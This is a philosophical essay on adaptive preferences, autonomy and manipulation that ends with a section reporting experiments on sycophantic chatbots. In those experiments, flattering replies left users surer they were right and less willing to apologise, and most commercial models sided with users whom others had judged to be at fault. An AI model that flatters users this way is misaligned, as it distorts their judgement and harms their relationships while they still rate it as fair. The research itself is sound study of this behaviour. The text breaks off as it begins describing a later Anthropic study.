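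Baber also questions Nussbaum's evidence. Nussbaum writes that Jayamma seemed to lack a sense of herself as a person with rights, but Baber objects that Nussbaum never discussed rights or personhood with the women she describes. Someone who does not protest may have concluded, correctly, that protest is useless. This is a fair criticism of how much Nussbaum infers from silence, but it is weaker against the account of Vasanti, whom Nussbaum describes as having wanted the violence to stop.

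Baber uses the hostages in a 1973 Stockholm bank robbery as an example of people whose preferences really did change. They became attached to their captors, refused help from officials and, once freed, defended the robbers. One of them, Kristin Ehnmark, later described a situation in which "all your values, the morals you have, change in some way". Unlike the hostages, Nussbaum's women took the chance of something better when it came. Baber accepts that adaptive preferences exist but thinks they are rare among deprived women.

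The women of Andhra Pradesh are a harder case to interpret than Baber allows. Baber thinks they learned that improvement was possible and decided it was worth asking for. But the programme also taught them to see their conditions as unhealthy, so we cannot tell whether they had always wanted clean water or had learned to want it. Offering them the water before the lessons would have been a better test.

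Baber also discusses attitudes to wife-beating. In one global survey, 96% of women in Rwanda said that it could be justified. Baber suspects that many respondents to such surveys were describing the local rules, perhaps because they had never heard of any others. In Nigeria, the proportion of women who accepted wife-beating fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Education and household wealth were the most consistent predictors of rejecting it across the countries studied, which Baber attributes to educated women learning how people live elsewhere.

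This explanation stretches the idea of information. A woman who learns that her family would take her in has learned a fact. If she comes to believe that no husband may beat his wife, she has also changed her values. If that counts as becoming better informed, the convert's leaders can say they informed him about an alternative moral code. Baber would need some way to distinguish her case from his, and Nussbaum would say that this requires a view of what is good for people.

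In practice, the two philosophers agree about most of these women. Nussbaum objects to counting all *existing* preferences equally, and Baber counts only informed ones. Both conclude that the villagers should have clean water. They would disagree about a woman who understood all the alternatives, had a real offer of a better life and still turned it down. Baber's theory implies that she is better off with what she prefers. Nussbaum would let her live that way but would not accept her preference as a reason to withhold the capability.

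### Is adaptation the problem?

The philosopher Dale Dorsey takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, but he argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. According to *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (Eftekhari, 2021), Dorsey thinks something else always explains what has gone wrong.

Nussbaum's treatment of habit supports him. She excludes a habitual preference to do without something on the list, but counts an equally habitual preference to have it. If adaptation were the defect, she would have to exclude both. Her abandoned opera career also shows that adapting can be harmless. Jayamma's case troubles her because the pay is unjust, and it would be just as unjust if Jayamma had accepted it for another reason, such as a religious belief about women's work.

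This objection does more damage to the label "adaptive preference" than to the argument against relying on preference satisfaction. Nussbaum says her standard is substantive, so she can agree with Dorsey and still conclude that preference satisfaction is the wrong measure. The objection is more serious for Elster, because he tried to find the defect in how the preferences form. Eftekhari, who argues that adaptive preferences are irrational, remarks that philosophers have proposed many explanations of what makes them problematic and have not agreed on one.

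Adaptation still matters if we treat people's approval as evidence. Suppose people in a village would say they were content whether or not they had enough to eat. We could then learn nothing about their food supply from their contentment. In the Calcutta survey, the widows were more deprived than the widowers but reported far less ill health. Anyone using those answers to decide where to send a doctor would have chosen the widowers. Adaptation gives us a reason not to infer from the widows' attitudes that they were well, but it does not make those attitudes bad.

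In *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2018), Rosa Terlazzo challenges the premise that satisfying adaptive preferences does not make a life go well. She argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another, because *transformative experiences* change what a person cares about. After such an experience, what a person has adapted to wanting may now be better for her than the alternatives. But from her standpoint before the change, a different transformation, without adaptation, might have been better for her.

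Suppose a girl gives up a place at college because her family expects her to marry. Twenty years later she cares most about her household and her standing in the village, and has no wish to study. On Terlazzo's view, that life may now be better for her than a degree would be. She may still have been better off if, at eighteen, she had gone to college and come to value that life instead. Terlazzo argues that both judgements hold on the most widely defended theories of well-being.

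If Terlazzo is right, Nussbaum's second premise is too strong, because satisfying a deformed preference can benefit the person who now has it. Much of Nussbaum's political conclusion still holds, since the village should still keep college places open for the next girls. But the earlier standpoint is less useful for someone like Jayamma if her expectations formed in early childhood. Terlazzo's view also implies, awkwardly, that if the retreat changed the convert thoroughly enough, life in the group may now be best for him, although he would have been better off if he had never gone.

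### Who gets to apply the label

Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they would not choose to be rid of their disabilities. Outsiders often reply that these people have merely adapted to something bad. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes opposes this use of the idea, warning that it lets outsiders dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives. She has also argued that a theory like Nussbaum's would treat the preferences of many physically disabled people as adaptive.

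The outsider's reply can easily become circular. Saying that a deaf woman has adapted to a bad situation assumes that deafness is bad for her, which she denies. If the outsider then treats her denial as a symptom of adaptation, nothing she could say would count against the diagnosis. The outsider also cannot rely on the fact that she has grown used to her body, since everyone has grown used to theirs. Nussbaum points out that people are probably better off for having given up the childhood wish to fly.

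The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* links the assumption that disability makes people badly off to denying disabled infants life-saving treatment and to valuing disabled lives less when setting healthcare priorities.

One can reject that assumption and still accept that disabled people sometimes adapt to bad conditions. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, considers accounts that define adaptive preferences by a lack of autonomy and others that define them by their effect on well-being. He argues that, on either kind of account, blanket claims that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgements of their own lives should be rejected. Any claim of distortion would need support from the particular case.

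*Disability, rationality, and justice* distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to the person's well-being from those that are a poor guide to what justice requires. Only the first kind are irrational. For example, a wheelchair user may have stopped minding that steps keep her out of the town hall. She may be right that her life is going well, and sensible not to dwell on the steps, but the council cannot cite her attitude as a reason not to build a ramp.

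Women in poor countries have a similar complaint when foreign observers describe their preferences as deformed. Nussbaum replies that people also make this judgement about themselves. Jawaharlal Nehru, writing in a British prison, said that Indians under British rule had acquired the outlook of a good country-house servant, whose highest ambition was promotion within the household. He took this as a reason to demand independence. But Nehru was criticising a group he belonged to, unlike a visitor who tells Jayamma what she has failed to notice.

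The philosopher Serene Khader tries to keep the idea of adaptive preferences while limiting this kind of misuse. Under her 2011 definition, which Robeyns quotes, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that did not promote her basic flourishing, and if we do not think she would have formed it under conditions that did. Khader leaves "flourishing" somewhat vague and considers only its basic elements, because people from different cultures agree more about those.

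The definition excludes Nussbaum's opera ambitions, because someone can flourish without being a great singer. It also excludes a deaf woman's contentment with being deaf, unless there is an independent reason to think deafness prevents her from flourishing. It would include a mother's belief that she should always eat last and least, if the belief left her malnourished and she would not have formed it in a household with enough food and equal treatment. The definition does not require her to have wanted more in the past or to be irrational now. It may not cover the convert, because if his group feeds him well and gives him friends and useful work, his new values could be compatible with basic flourishing, whatever the leaders did to produce them.

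Khader also describes three mistakes outsiders tend to make, which correspond closely to the critics' complaints. Outsiders may look for a psychological explanation when the real obstacle is a lack of options, as Baber thinks Nussbaum did with Jayamma. They may overlook a trade-off, such as Vasanti's acceptance of violence in exchange for a home. They may also fail to recognise a good life because it is unfamiliar, which is Barnes's concern about disability.

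To guard against these mistakes, Khader proposes that a development worker who suspects adaptive preferences should begin by talking with the people concerned to find out how the preferences affect their basic flourishing. If the suspicion still seems justified, the worker discusses it with them, and together they look for a strategy for change. The people remain agents throughout, and what they say can show that the suspicion was wrong.

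Suppose a development worker visits the contented woman from the first section, who left school at nine and has no interest in evening classes. The woman might be afraid of her husband's reaction, in which case the problem is her husband and not her preference. Or she might say that the classes are free, her husband has no objection, and she would still rather spend the evening with her neighbours. Her preference formed under bad circumstances, so it meets Khader's second condition. It meets the first only if she needs more schooling to flourish. The third is difficult to apply, because in better circumstances she would have stayed at school and might not need the classes. If the two women still disagree after discussing this, the worker can keep a place open for her, but to call the preference adaptive, the worker would have to trust her own view of flourishing over the other woman's.

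## Indoctrination and whether a value's history matters

Even if the convert's new life meets all his basic needs, something seems wrong with how he acquired his values. Yet on one influential view, a desire is a person's own if she endorses it, regardless of how she acquired it.

### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known account of this kind in 1971. It starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt says that someone has a *second-order volition* when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a different desire to move him, but he acts on the craving anyway. Lecture notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that this addict can meaningfully describe what moves him as "a force other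 than his own". A willing addict has the same craving and is happy to act on it. As Scanlon explains, Frankfurt thinks the willing addict acts freely and is responsible for taking the drug, but lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that the desire he acts on is the one he wants to act on.

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but writers on autonomy adopted his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*.

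Gary Watson asked what is so special about second-order volitions, since a person may hold them as thoughtlessly as any other desire. Frankfurt had said that she can decisively commit to one of her desires, but Watson thought this was an arbitrary place to stop. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt accepted the criticism and called his earlier idea "terribly obscure". Frankfurt later gave more weight to wholeheartedness, which means having no reservations about a desire that fits well with the rest of one's outlook.

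The convert wholeheartedly wants to obey the leaders and wants that desire to govern his life. But the leaders produced his endorsement along with the desire, so it cannot show that the desire is his own. The philosopher Robert Kane makes this objection using B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, in which planners condition people from childhood to want only what they can have. Nobody in the community needs to be coerced or punished. Everyone has the desires they want to have, and the founder calls the community the freest place on earth.

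### Ann and Beth

The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined a case in which someone is brainwashed into holding ordinary values. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has thought through over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists, without telling either woman, to find out which values make Ann so productive, and brainwashers to instil those values in Beth and erase any that compete with them.

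Beth is surprised to find that she loves her work and that her social life bores her. She supposes that she had grown tired of her old life without noticing. When she examines her new values, she approves of them completely, because she now judges them by Ann's priorities. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (2019) describes her as both wanting to study and wanting to have that desire.

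Ann and Beth now match in every respect that Frankfurt considers, but only Ann seems to own her values. Mele concludes that the difference must lie in how they acquired those values. His historical condition applies to values that a person cannot get rid of at the time she acts on them, such as a parent's love for a child. Roughly, she does not act freely on such a value if someone forced it on her by means that bypassed her ability to assess it critically.

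This constraint is procedural. It applies to how Beth acquired her values, so the verdict would be the same whether the brainwashers had made her devoted to gardening or to fraud. It also explains why her approval of those values counts for so little. Her approval shows that the brainwashers were competent, and they would have obtained it whichever values they had chosen.

The condition is harder to apply to the convert, because his leaders gave him arguments but also kept him short of sleep, which weakened his ability to assess those arguments without quite bypassing it. The addict's case is difficult for the opposite reason. If the clinic's staff gave her a medicine that blocked her craving, they changed her without appealing to her reason, but they may also have enabled her to think clearly for the first time in years.

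### Reflecting on where a value came from

Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, considers how a person would respond to a value's history. Suppose a woman has forgotten that she was once kidnapped and tortured, and she remains devoted to her revolutionary cause only because of it. If learning this would make her disavow the cause, she is not autonomous with respect to it. Autonomy does not require her to approve of the history itself. A man may think that his parents were too strict and still accept the character their strictness gave him.

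Christman's test is whether the person would feel *alienated* from the value if she reflected on how it arose. Someone alienated from a trait wants to reject it and feels it as an outside force. Ordinary mixed feelings do not count, since everyone has some. The reflection can be hypothetical, and it considers one trait at a time, so nobody has to assess their whole personality at once from the outside. Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, objects that Christman wavers between excluding all alienation and excluding only deep alienation. If only deep alienation is excluded, the test may be too weak, because someone could be quite estranged from a value that still passes.

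The convert would pass even a stricter version, because he already knows how the leaders treated him and thanks them for it. Beth might pass too. If she learned she had been brainwashed, she might be furious with the dean and still spend the weekend working on philosophy, because she now cares about it most.

Christman therefore adds that the reflection must not result from distorting factors that guarantee its outcome. His examples are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that keeps a person from considering other ideas, and schooling that severely limits the chance to raise questions. Without this condition, a value could pass the test even if a manipulator had controlled both the value and the person's reflection on it.

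With this clause, Christman requires more than self-endorsement. If we ask the convert whether isolation has distorted his thinking, he will say that he has never thought more clearly, but he reaches this answer by the thinking we are asking about. Someone has to judge his reflection by a standard that he does not set. Gerald Dworkin has a similar requirement, called procedural independence, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* notes that theorists who rely on it have to explain what it involves.

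One way to do so, suggested by Christman's word "guarantee", is to ask whether the process would have produced approval whatever it taught. If retreats like the convert's produce grateful believers in any doctrine the leaders choose, their gratitude is no evidence about the doctrine. If some patients leave a clinic angry, or leave to go back to heroin, the clinic has not guaranteed the approval of those who are grateful. But most parents could not stop loving their children by reflecting on it either, and that hardly shows that their thinking is distorted. Christman accepts that the clause needs refining, because everyone's self-reflection is distorted in some ways.

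The clause may also exclude too few cases. In his notes for the encyclopedia, Christman doubts that the oppressed people in the usual examples are effectively prevented from reflecting at all. The contented woman can reflect, and she might not feel alienated from anything she found. A review of *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews confirms that, on Christman's account, a life of deep and unquestioned commitments can be autonomous. Enoch, by contrast, holds that preferences causally shaped by injustice are deficient in autonomy.

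### The reply that only the present counts

Frankfurt was unmoved by cases like Beth's. He accepted that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and said the person would then be responsible for acting on it. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether they include another person's plans. He wrote that "the fact that someone is a pig warrants treating him like a pig," unless the person is a pig against his will.

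The dispute is part of a larger one about whether people can be responsible for what they do if earlier events determine everything that happens. Some philosophers argue that they cannot, because manipulated people are not responsible and a determined person is no different from a manipulated one in any relevant way. One can answer by finding a relevant difference, as Mele does with history. Michael McKenna calls this a soft-line reply. In a *hard-line* reply, one denies that manipulation removes responsibility. McKenna (2014) defends a hard-line reply in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, though he admits that it is attractive to think manipulated people are not responsible.

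McKenna had earlier tried to make the hard line more plausible with an invented woman, Suzie Instant. A god creates her in a moment as a healthy thirty-year-old with false memories of a normal life, in which she worked hard to become who she is. In another world, the god creates only a fertilised egg, which grows up in the ordinary way into Suzie Normal, who at thirty is exactly like Suzie Instant. Each woman chooses to work on an article over the weekend instead of going to her sister's wedding. If Suzie Normal acts freely, it seems arbitrary to say that Suzie Instant does not, merely because her character formed in a moment instead of over thirty years. If Suzie Instant can act freely with no past, it is less obvious that Beth needs the right kind of past to do so.

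McKenna also explains why we might be reluctant to hold Beth responsible even if she is responsible. Ann is responsible for more than Beth is, because she built her own character as well as acting on it. The dean has also wronged Beth, and our sympathy may make us go easy on her. Yet if Beth insulted your child or cheated you out of money, and you could see that she understood what she was doing as well as Ann would, you might well resent it. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* goes further, arguing that how people acquire their values is largely irrelevant to their responsibility. McKenna long stayed neutral about this, then proposed a modest historical theory in 2016.

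Most of this argument is about blame. We can blame Beth for cheating without accepting her opinion of the dean's methods. If she learns what he did and thanks him for it, the hard-liner can say that her gratitude is truly hers, and that she is responsible for any harm she does by recommending the treatment to others. That doesn't show the treatment was good for her. Even if the hard-liner is right that a convert's approval is his own, that gives us no reason to treat it as proof that his conversion was an improvement.

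### Where the first values come from

Nobody consents to their first values. By the time a child is old enough to agree to her parents' language, manners or religion, she does so with values that other people helped to give her. If a value were a person's own only when she had chosen it on the basis of values that were already her own, no one could own any values.

Joel Feinberg faced this regress in his work on what he called the child's right to an open future. A self that determined its own character would already need a character to do it with. Feinberg answered that self-determination comes in degrees. Very small children contribute a little to what they become, and older children contribute more, but there is no point at which a finished self suddenly takes over. Robert Noggle, writing about the paradox of self-creation, also accepts that a person's first self cannot be her own creation.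 It forms gradually from influences she did not choose, and later changes can be her own if they develop from that self in the right way.

*On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, a discussion of Mele's 2019 book, makes a similar division. It pairs Mele's historical requirement for developed agents with a nonhistorical theory for those just starting out, such as toddlers. This gives us a way to distinguish parents from the dean, because the brainwashers overrode Beth's considered values, while a newborn has no such values to override.

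But that difference would also excuse the planners in *Walden Two*, because they start in early childhood. McKenna imagines another version of Ann who helps to show what is missing. She soaks up the values of her parents, who are obsessive professors, without ever questioning them. She has no considered values of her own for a brainwasher to destroy, but brainwashing her still seems wrong. McKenna suggests that it would rob her of the *opportunity* to shape her values for herself, even though she has never used it.

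Feinberg's right to an open future protects the same opportunity by limiting what parents may do. A child can exercise some of her rights, such as the right to choose a religion, only when she grows up, and he argues that her parents must not close off those choices in the meantime. They may take her to church, but they should not leave her unable to live any other way. On this view, whether an upbringing is acceptable depends partly on what the child can do with her values later. How much she must be able to do is unclear. McKenna worries that few people have had much chance to assess the values they act on, and that those who did often had little basis for assessing them.

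### A creed and a times table

Philosophers of education have proposed four criteria for distinguishing indoctrination from other teaching: what someone teaches, how they teach it, what they intend, and whether the pupil ends up closed-minded. We can apply these criteria to a seven-year-old who learns from her parents that God hears her prayers, and from her teacher that seven eights are fifty-six.

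| Proposed mark | The creed | The times table |
|---|---|---|
| Content: the claim is not known to be true | Present, according to most critics of religious teaching | Absent, since anyone can prove it |
| Method: the child learns without being given reasons | Present if she learns by repetition, song and trust in adults | Present for the same reason |
| Intention: the adult wants her to believe it whatever the evidence | Depends on the parents | Usually absent, though the teacher wants the answer to stick |
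| Closed-mindedness: she cannot seriously consider that it is false | Depends on how the adults treat her doubts | She may never doubt it, but she can check it by counting |

Defining indoctrination by method alone would wrongly count most primary school teachers as indoctrinators, because small children cannot follow the reasons for much of what they need to know. Defining it by content distinguishes the two lessons, but overlooks that a teacher could use threats to make pupils believe something true. The content definition is even harder to apply to values, since people disagree about what would prove that kindness matters.

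Ivan Snook, who defended intention as the mark of indoctrination in the 1970s, thought that indoctrinators mean their pupils to believe something regardless of the evidence. That describes the convert's leaders well, but it may not describe parents who grew up in a closed community themselves and are only passing on what they take to be obvious. Their daughter could become as unable to question the creed as if they had intended it.

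Closed-mindedness is the feature of indoctrination that matters most for self-endorsement. If a girl learns that doubt is a sin, as an adult she will feel guilty whenever she starts to wonder whether her upbringing was good for her, and will probably stop. Her approval of it is then close to what Christman calls a guaranteed result. If her parents instead answered her questions and let her meet people who disagreed, her approval at thirty is better evidence that her upbringing was good for her, even though she learned the same prayers.

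With values, a closed mind is hard to distinguish from a firm one. Parents who teach a child not to be cruel rarely want her to keep an open mind about it, and they would be alarmed if a clever argument changed her mind. Saying that she has good reasons for her firmness and the indoctrinated believer does not reintroduces a judgement about content, which the procedural view was meant to avoid.

### Attitudes made to be satisfied

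Beth's dean wanted her to produce more philosophy, but a manipulator could have kinder motives. Michael St. Jules, adapting an example by the philosopher Richard Arneson, imagines a pill that changes what a person cares about and makes his life better by every subjective measure. In the example, Arneson loves his spouse Sam, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and would be happy without the pill. If he takes it, he will care only about learning more about the world. He will leave Sam and his career, live modestly and spend his days reading science. Over his lifetime he will have more pleasure, more satisfaction with his life and more satisfied desires. He will have no false beliefs about any of this and no wish to go back.

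If well-being is just the lifetime total of any of these things, the pill is good for him. St. Jules points out that a utilitarian who held this view would have reason to force the pill on him, leaving aside its effects on others and the practical case for respecting consent. Derek Parfit had objected to adding up satisfied desires. He imagined injecting someone with a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a very strong desire for another dose each morning, and then supplying the doses for life. The victim would rather not be an addict, but the total goes up each morning because another strong desire is satisfied.

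Full-information theories do not clearly imply that taking the pill is bad. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes how defenders of these theories keep adding requirements for the ideal advisor. Even with full information, people may lack the experience, training or personality to appreciate something good. A shy man might love singing on stage if he were not shy. The advisor would therefore have to consider each option from the standpoint of everyone the person could become. In Arneson's case, that includes the man as he would be after taking the pill. We would already need to know what is good for him to say whether his personality before or after the pill makes him the better judge.

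Noggle proposes that a person's good depends on the central concerns that make him who he is. On such a view, the pill seems to partly replace Arneson more than it benefits him. The philosopher Richard Chappell similarly suggested, in response to St. Jules, that the more someone manipulates my values, the less the future person is me, so any gain in welfare has to outweigh that loss. St. Jules agrees that identity matters but doubts that it explains everything, since people do not become someone else whenever they stop loving a person.

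His own explanation is that we have reason to satisfy the preferences people have, but no reason to create new preferences just to satisfy them. Arneson wants to stay with Sam. If he refuses the pill, the passion for science never exists, and nobody is worse off for its absence. Not every view of this kind condemns the pill. St. Jules notes that some of them judge each outcome by the preferences people would have in it. Whichever choice Arneson made would then be right by the preferences he ended up with, so it would ratify itself.

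Other theories give other answers. One could deny that the two lives are comparable, and Arneson himself has written that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. Under a theory like Nussbaum's, we would look at what the pill makes people want. St. Jules chose science, while in Arneson's original version the pill leaves him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television.

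In an example from Dale Dorsey, Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can take the last tests, which she would pass, or swallow a pill that makes her prefer to remain a pilot. Either way she will get what she wants. Dorsey thinks she owes it to herself to take the tests. The pill would change her preferences much as the fox's changed in the fable, when he stopped wanting grapes he couldn't reach. But Faith can become an astronaut, so she has no frustration to escape.

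Chappell objects that replacing preferences is sometimes plainly good, as when parents help a child develop new interests. St. Jules replies that parents often discover what a child was already disposed to enjoy. This reply fits a girl who loves the piano from her first lesson better than one whose parents have to make her practise for years before she likes it, as Amy's did with tennis.

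## Experiments on people who approve of influences on them

A philosopher can stipulate that a pill or a brainwasher produced someone's approval, but a psychologist studying real people first has to show that something changed them at all, which can be surprisingly hard.

### Liking what one chose

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked 225 women students to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a radio. He let each student choose one of two products to take home, then asked her to rate all eight again. Students who had chosen between two products they had liked about equally tended to rate the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower than before. Psychologists call this widening gap the *spreading of alternatives* and Brehm's procedure the *free-choice paradigm*.

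The standard explanation was cognitive dissonance. Turning down something attractive is uncomfortable, and thinking less of it relieves the discomfort, as it did for Elster's fox. On this explanation, the students were later satisfied with their choices partly because they had made them. Other researchers reported the same effect in amnesia patients, four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys.

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that Brehm's method would find spreading even in people whose preferences never changed. Suppose a woman's liking for poster A is fixed at 8 out of 10 and her liking for poster B at 6, but each rating she gives is equally likely to be a point too low, exactly right or a point too high. In the first round she happens to rate both posters 7, so the experimenter treats them as equally attractive and offers her a choice between them.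 She takes A because she likes it more. In the second round her ratings will average 8 for A and 6 for B.

Spreading is the change in the chosen item's rating minus the change in the rejected item's rating, which here averages

(8 − 7) − (6 − 7) = 2.

The experimenter records a two-point shift, although the participant likes each poster exactly as much as before. Her choice revealed a difference that did not show up in her first ratings. If the experimenter had tossed a coin to decide which poster to give her, she would have received A and B equally often. The spread would then have averaged +2 when she received A and −2 when she received B, or zero overall.

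Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated a larger version of this example, with ten participants whose preferences were fixed rating 80 items, and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. Chosen items still rose relative to rejected ones. The false effect was larger after difficult choices than after easy ones, because the experimenter learns little from an easy choice that the first ratings had not already shown. Dissonance theory predicts the same difference, so researchers could not use it to show that dissonance had occurred.

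In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi later found a mathematical error in Chen and Risen's general proof, though they recovered part of the result. The poster example does not depend on that proof. It shows that spreading can appear without any change in preference, which is enough to make the older experiments inconclusive.

Researchers then looked for designs that avoided the problem. In *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, Holden (2009) asked participants to compare the items. He found no change in preferences after choices between items that people liked unequally, and at most weak evidence of change when they liked the items equally.

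Sharot (2010) used *blind choice*, which works like the coin toss. Participants rated holiday destinations and then chose between pairs of them without knowing which was which. The experimenters said that the names had flashed on the screen too briefly to read, but had shown only meaningless strings of characters. After learning what they had supposedly picked, participants rated those destinations higher than before. They did not do so when a computer had made the pick. Existing preferences could not have guided a blind choice, so the rise is much better evidence that believing one has chosen something makes one like it more.

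Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled several dozen studies designed to avoid Chen and Risen's objection, and still found a modest effect. So people probably do talk themselves into liking what they chose, though less than Brehm's method suggested. The objection also gives a reason to trust some of the approval people express after a decision, since a woman who is glad she took poster A may have preferred it all along.

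### After an early failure

The six experiments in *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?* (Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent, 2020) are closer to the fable than Brehm's, because his students all went home with something they liked and the fox did not. People made a first attempt at an unfamiliar task, and some of them, chosen at random, were told they had done badly. These people expected less happiness from a top score in a later round than did people who were told they had done well.

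When the researchers then told participants that they had achieved the top score, those who had failed earlier were happier than they had predicted. This suggests that they had underestimated how good success would feel and had not really stopped caring about it.

The experiment could detect the mistake because the participants got what they had played down. Someone who gives up on university after a bad exam usually never finds out how she would have felt there, so her low opinion of it goes uncorrected. However, a score on an unfamiliar test matters little to anyone, and the participants had failed very recently. We can't tell from the study whether someone who had lived with a failure for twenty years would be as pleased by late success.

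### Defending an answer one did not give

In a 2005 experiment on how people explain their choices, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph instead.

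Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps when they happened. The figure rose to only about a quarter when the researchers included everyone who later claimed to have suspected something. The rest explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

People usually have only a weak preference between two strangers' faces, so it may not be surprising that they lose track of it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg ran the same kind of experiment on moral opinions. They surveyed 160 people on general principles and on issues then in the news. After participants had answered, a hidden patch on the form reversed the wording of two statements, so anyone who had agreed with a claim now appeared to have agreed with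 its opposite. When the experimenter asked them to explain their answers, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many gave coherent arguments for the view they had just rejected.

Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it, or may have been improvising to get through an awkward conversation. If so, their original opinions should return once the conversation is over. But in Johansson's (2013) study of choice blindness, participants who believed they had chosen a face they had rejected became more likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. Chen and Risen's objection cannot explain this result, because the swap separated what participants originally preferred from what they thought they had chosen.

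Strandberg and colleagues (2018) followed people for longer in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In a first experiment with 140 participants, they secretly reversed some answers to political questions. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later, their opinions had still shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was larger if the experimenters had asked them to give arguments for those answers. A second experiment with 232 participants had the same results.

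These participants could give reasons for opinions that the experimenters had reversed by a trick, and giving those reasons seems to have strengthened the opinions. An interviewer who heard only the arguments would have had trouble telling which opinions had been reversed. This suggests that being able to give reasons for a value is an unreliable sign that the value is one's own, though philosophers often treat it as a sign, as Colburn does with the cancer researcher.

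The participants did not know about the trick, so they did not endorse it, which makes them more like Beth than like the convert. They also told the experimenter that the answer was wrong in about half of the political reversals, so people do not accept just any opinion attributed to them.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Choice blindness experiments rely on sleight of hand, but chatbots can influence how people judge their own conduct in ordinary use. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them too much *sycophancy*. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of sycophancy in two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

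Two of the experiments used written scenarios based on four disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all four, the forum's readers had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant imagined being the poster and read a reply that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum.

In the other experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterward, participants rated how right they had been, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and how good the chatbot's responses were.

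The table gives the estimated difference that a flattering reply made compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that one was in the right | Willingness to repair | Quality rating | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, with warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Scenarios, with reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
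| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

In every experiment, people gave higher ratings to the replies that left them surer of themselves and less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Many also described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". According to Cheng and colleagues, people mentioned objectivity about as often whether the chatbot had flattered or criticised them, so their impression of its fairness would not have helped them distinguish flattery from criticism.

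The experiments had no neutral condition because the researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They compared flattery only with disapproval, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves. The flattering chatbot may also have got better ratings partly because the other one had instructions to condemn whatever the user had done, which would annoy people who had behaved well.

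In the live chats, nobody outside the conversation had judged who was in the wrong, so a participant who became less willing to apologise may have had little to apologise for. The scenarios are better evidence that flattery made people's judgment worse, but only if we accept the Reddit readers' verdict. All the participants lived in the United States. They answered immediately after reading or chatting, so the experiments cannot show whether the effects lasted. The experiments also measured people's opinions of a single quarrel, which can change while their values stay the same.

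Commercial chatbots flattered people in this way without special instructions when the researchers tested eleven models between March and August 2025. When forum readers had judged a post's author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time on average. Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbot, wrote in its account of a later study that sycophancy had been declining from one generation of models to the next but had not disappeared.

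### How users rated real conversations

That later study is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic. They analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not authentically their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

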